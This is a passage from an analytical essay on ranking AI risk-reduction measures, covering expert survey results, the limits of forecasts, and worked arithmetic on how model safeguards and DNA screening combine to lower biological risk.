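| Measure | Uuk and colleagues' respondents who put it in their top ten | Todd | Karnofsky |
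|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing or audits | 64% | Yes | Yes |
| Information security | 41% | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment | 17%, for training models to be harmless | Yes | Yes |
| Defences against pandemics | Not asked | Yes | No |
| A careful AI company | Not asked | No | Yes |

The disagreement about alignment is probably smaller than it looks. Uuk and colleagues asked about training methods that developers could already apply in 2024, such as human feedback, while Todd and Karnofsky want research into better methods. Karnofsky's list leaves out pandemics because it covers only misaligned AI.

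### How far can anyone trust these estimates?

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 such questions from a 2022 tournament and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Participants still disagreed widely about the distant future. A reader of the safety leaders' survey pointed out that the middle 90% of the tournament's non-zero estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ranged from under one in a million to 37%.

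Waiting a few years cannot settle that disagreement. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% and another puts it at 0.4%. The first estimate implies an 88% chance (0.9875¹⁰) of ten years without such an epidemic, and the second implies a 96% chance (0.996¹⁰). A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the second estimate, even though the two differ threefold. The effect of a safeguard on such a risk is just as hard to observe.

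Experts may also overrate the kind of work their own field does. Based on Uuk and colleagues' breakdown, about 76% of the AI safety specialists put outside audits in their top ten measures, compared with about 57% of other respondents. Many people in AI safety test models for a living, though the specialists may also favor audits because they know more about them. Only 8% of all respondents worked in industry, where the audits would take place.

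Some surveys also set aside the constraints that make measures weak in practice. For *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025), interviewers asked 48 experts which interventions they would choose with unlimited money and talent. That is a good way to collect ideas, but it leaves out limits such as the shortage of people who could check and repair code, which was the main constraint on Project Glasswing in 2026.

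Estimates this rough can still help identify weak measures. If a measure's supporters cannot describe any plausible assumptions under which it lowers risk by more than a hundredth of a percentage point, it probably isn't very effective. But the estimates aren't precise enough to show whether audits are better than incident reports.

### Why two reductions do not add up

The biological forecast gives one figure for both sets of safeguards together, so it doesn't show what each contributes. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards on AI models alone would lower the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.6%, and that DNA screening alone would lower it to 0.7%. The separate reductions of 0.65 and 0.55 points add up to 1.2 points, which would leave a risk of 0.05%, well below the 0.4% the experts expected with both in place.

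The sum is too large because it counts some attackers twice. Someone who gives up after a model refuses to help never places an order for DNA, so screening has nobody to stop. AI adds 0.95 points of risk in this scenario. The model safeguards alone leave 0.3 points of that, and screening alone leaves 0.4. If each blocks the same share of attackers whether or not the other is in place, then together they leave

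0.95 × (0.3 / 0.95) × (0.4 / 0.95) ≈ 0.13 points.

Adding the 0.3% baseline gives a total risk of about 0.43%, close to the experts' figure.

The value of each measure therefore depends on what is already in place. If the total with both is 0.4%, screening removes 0.55 points when it is introduced first but only 0.2 points when the model safeguards are already working. A ranking that tests each measure alone would list screening at 0.55 points whether or not the safeguards were in place.

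Two measures can also achieve more together than separately. Protection against jailbreaks does little if an attacker can download an equally capable model, and keeping weights private does little if the private models will answer any request. If each measure alone removed 0.1 points and both together removed 0.65, a funder who assessed them one at a time might reject both. If downloadable models come to give as much help with biology as the protected ones, jailbreak protection will do little to reduce this risk, and screening will remove closer to 0.55 points than 0.2.
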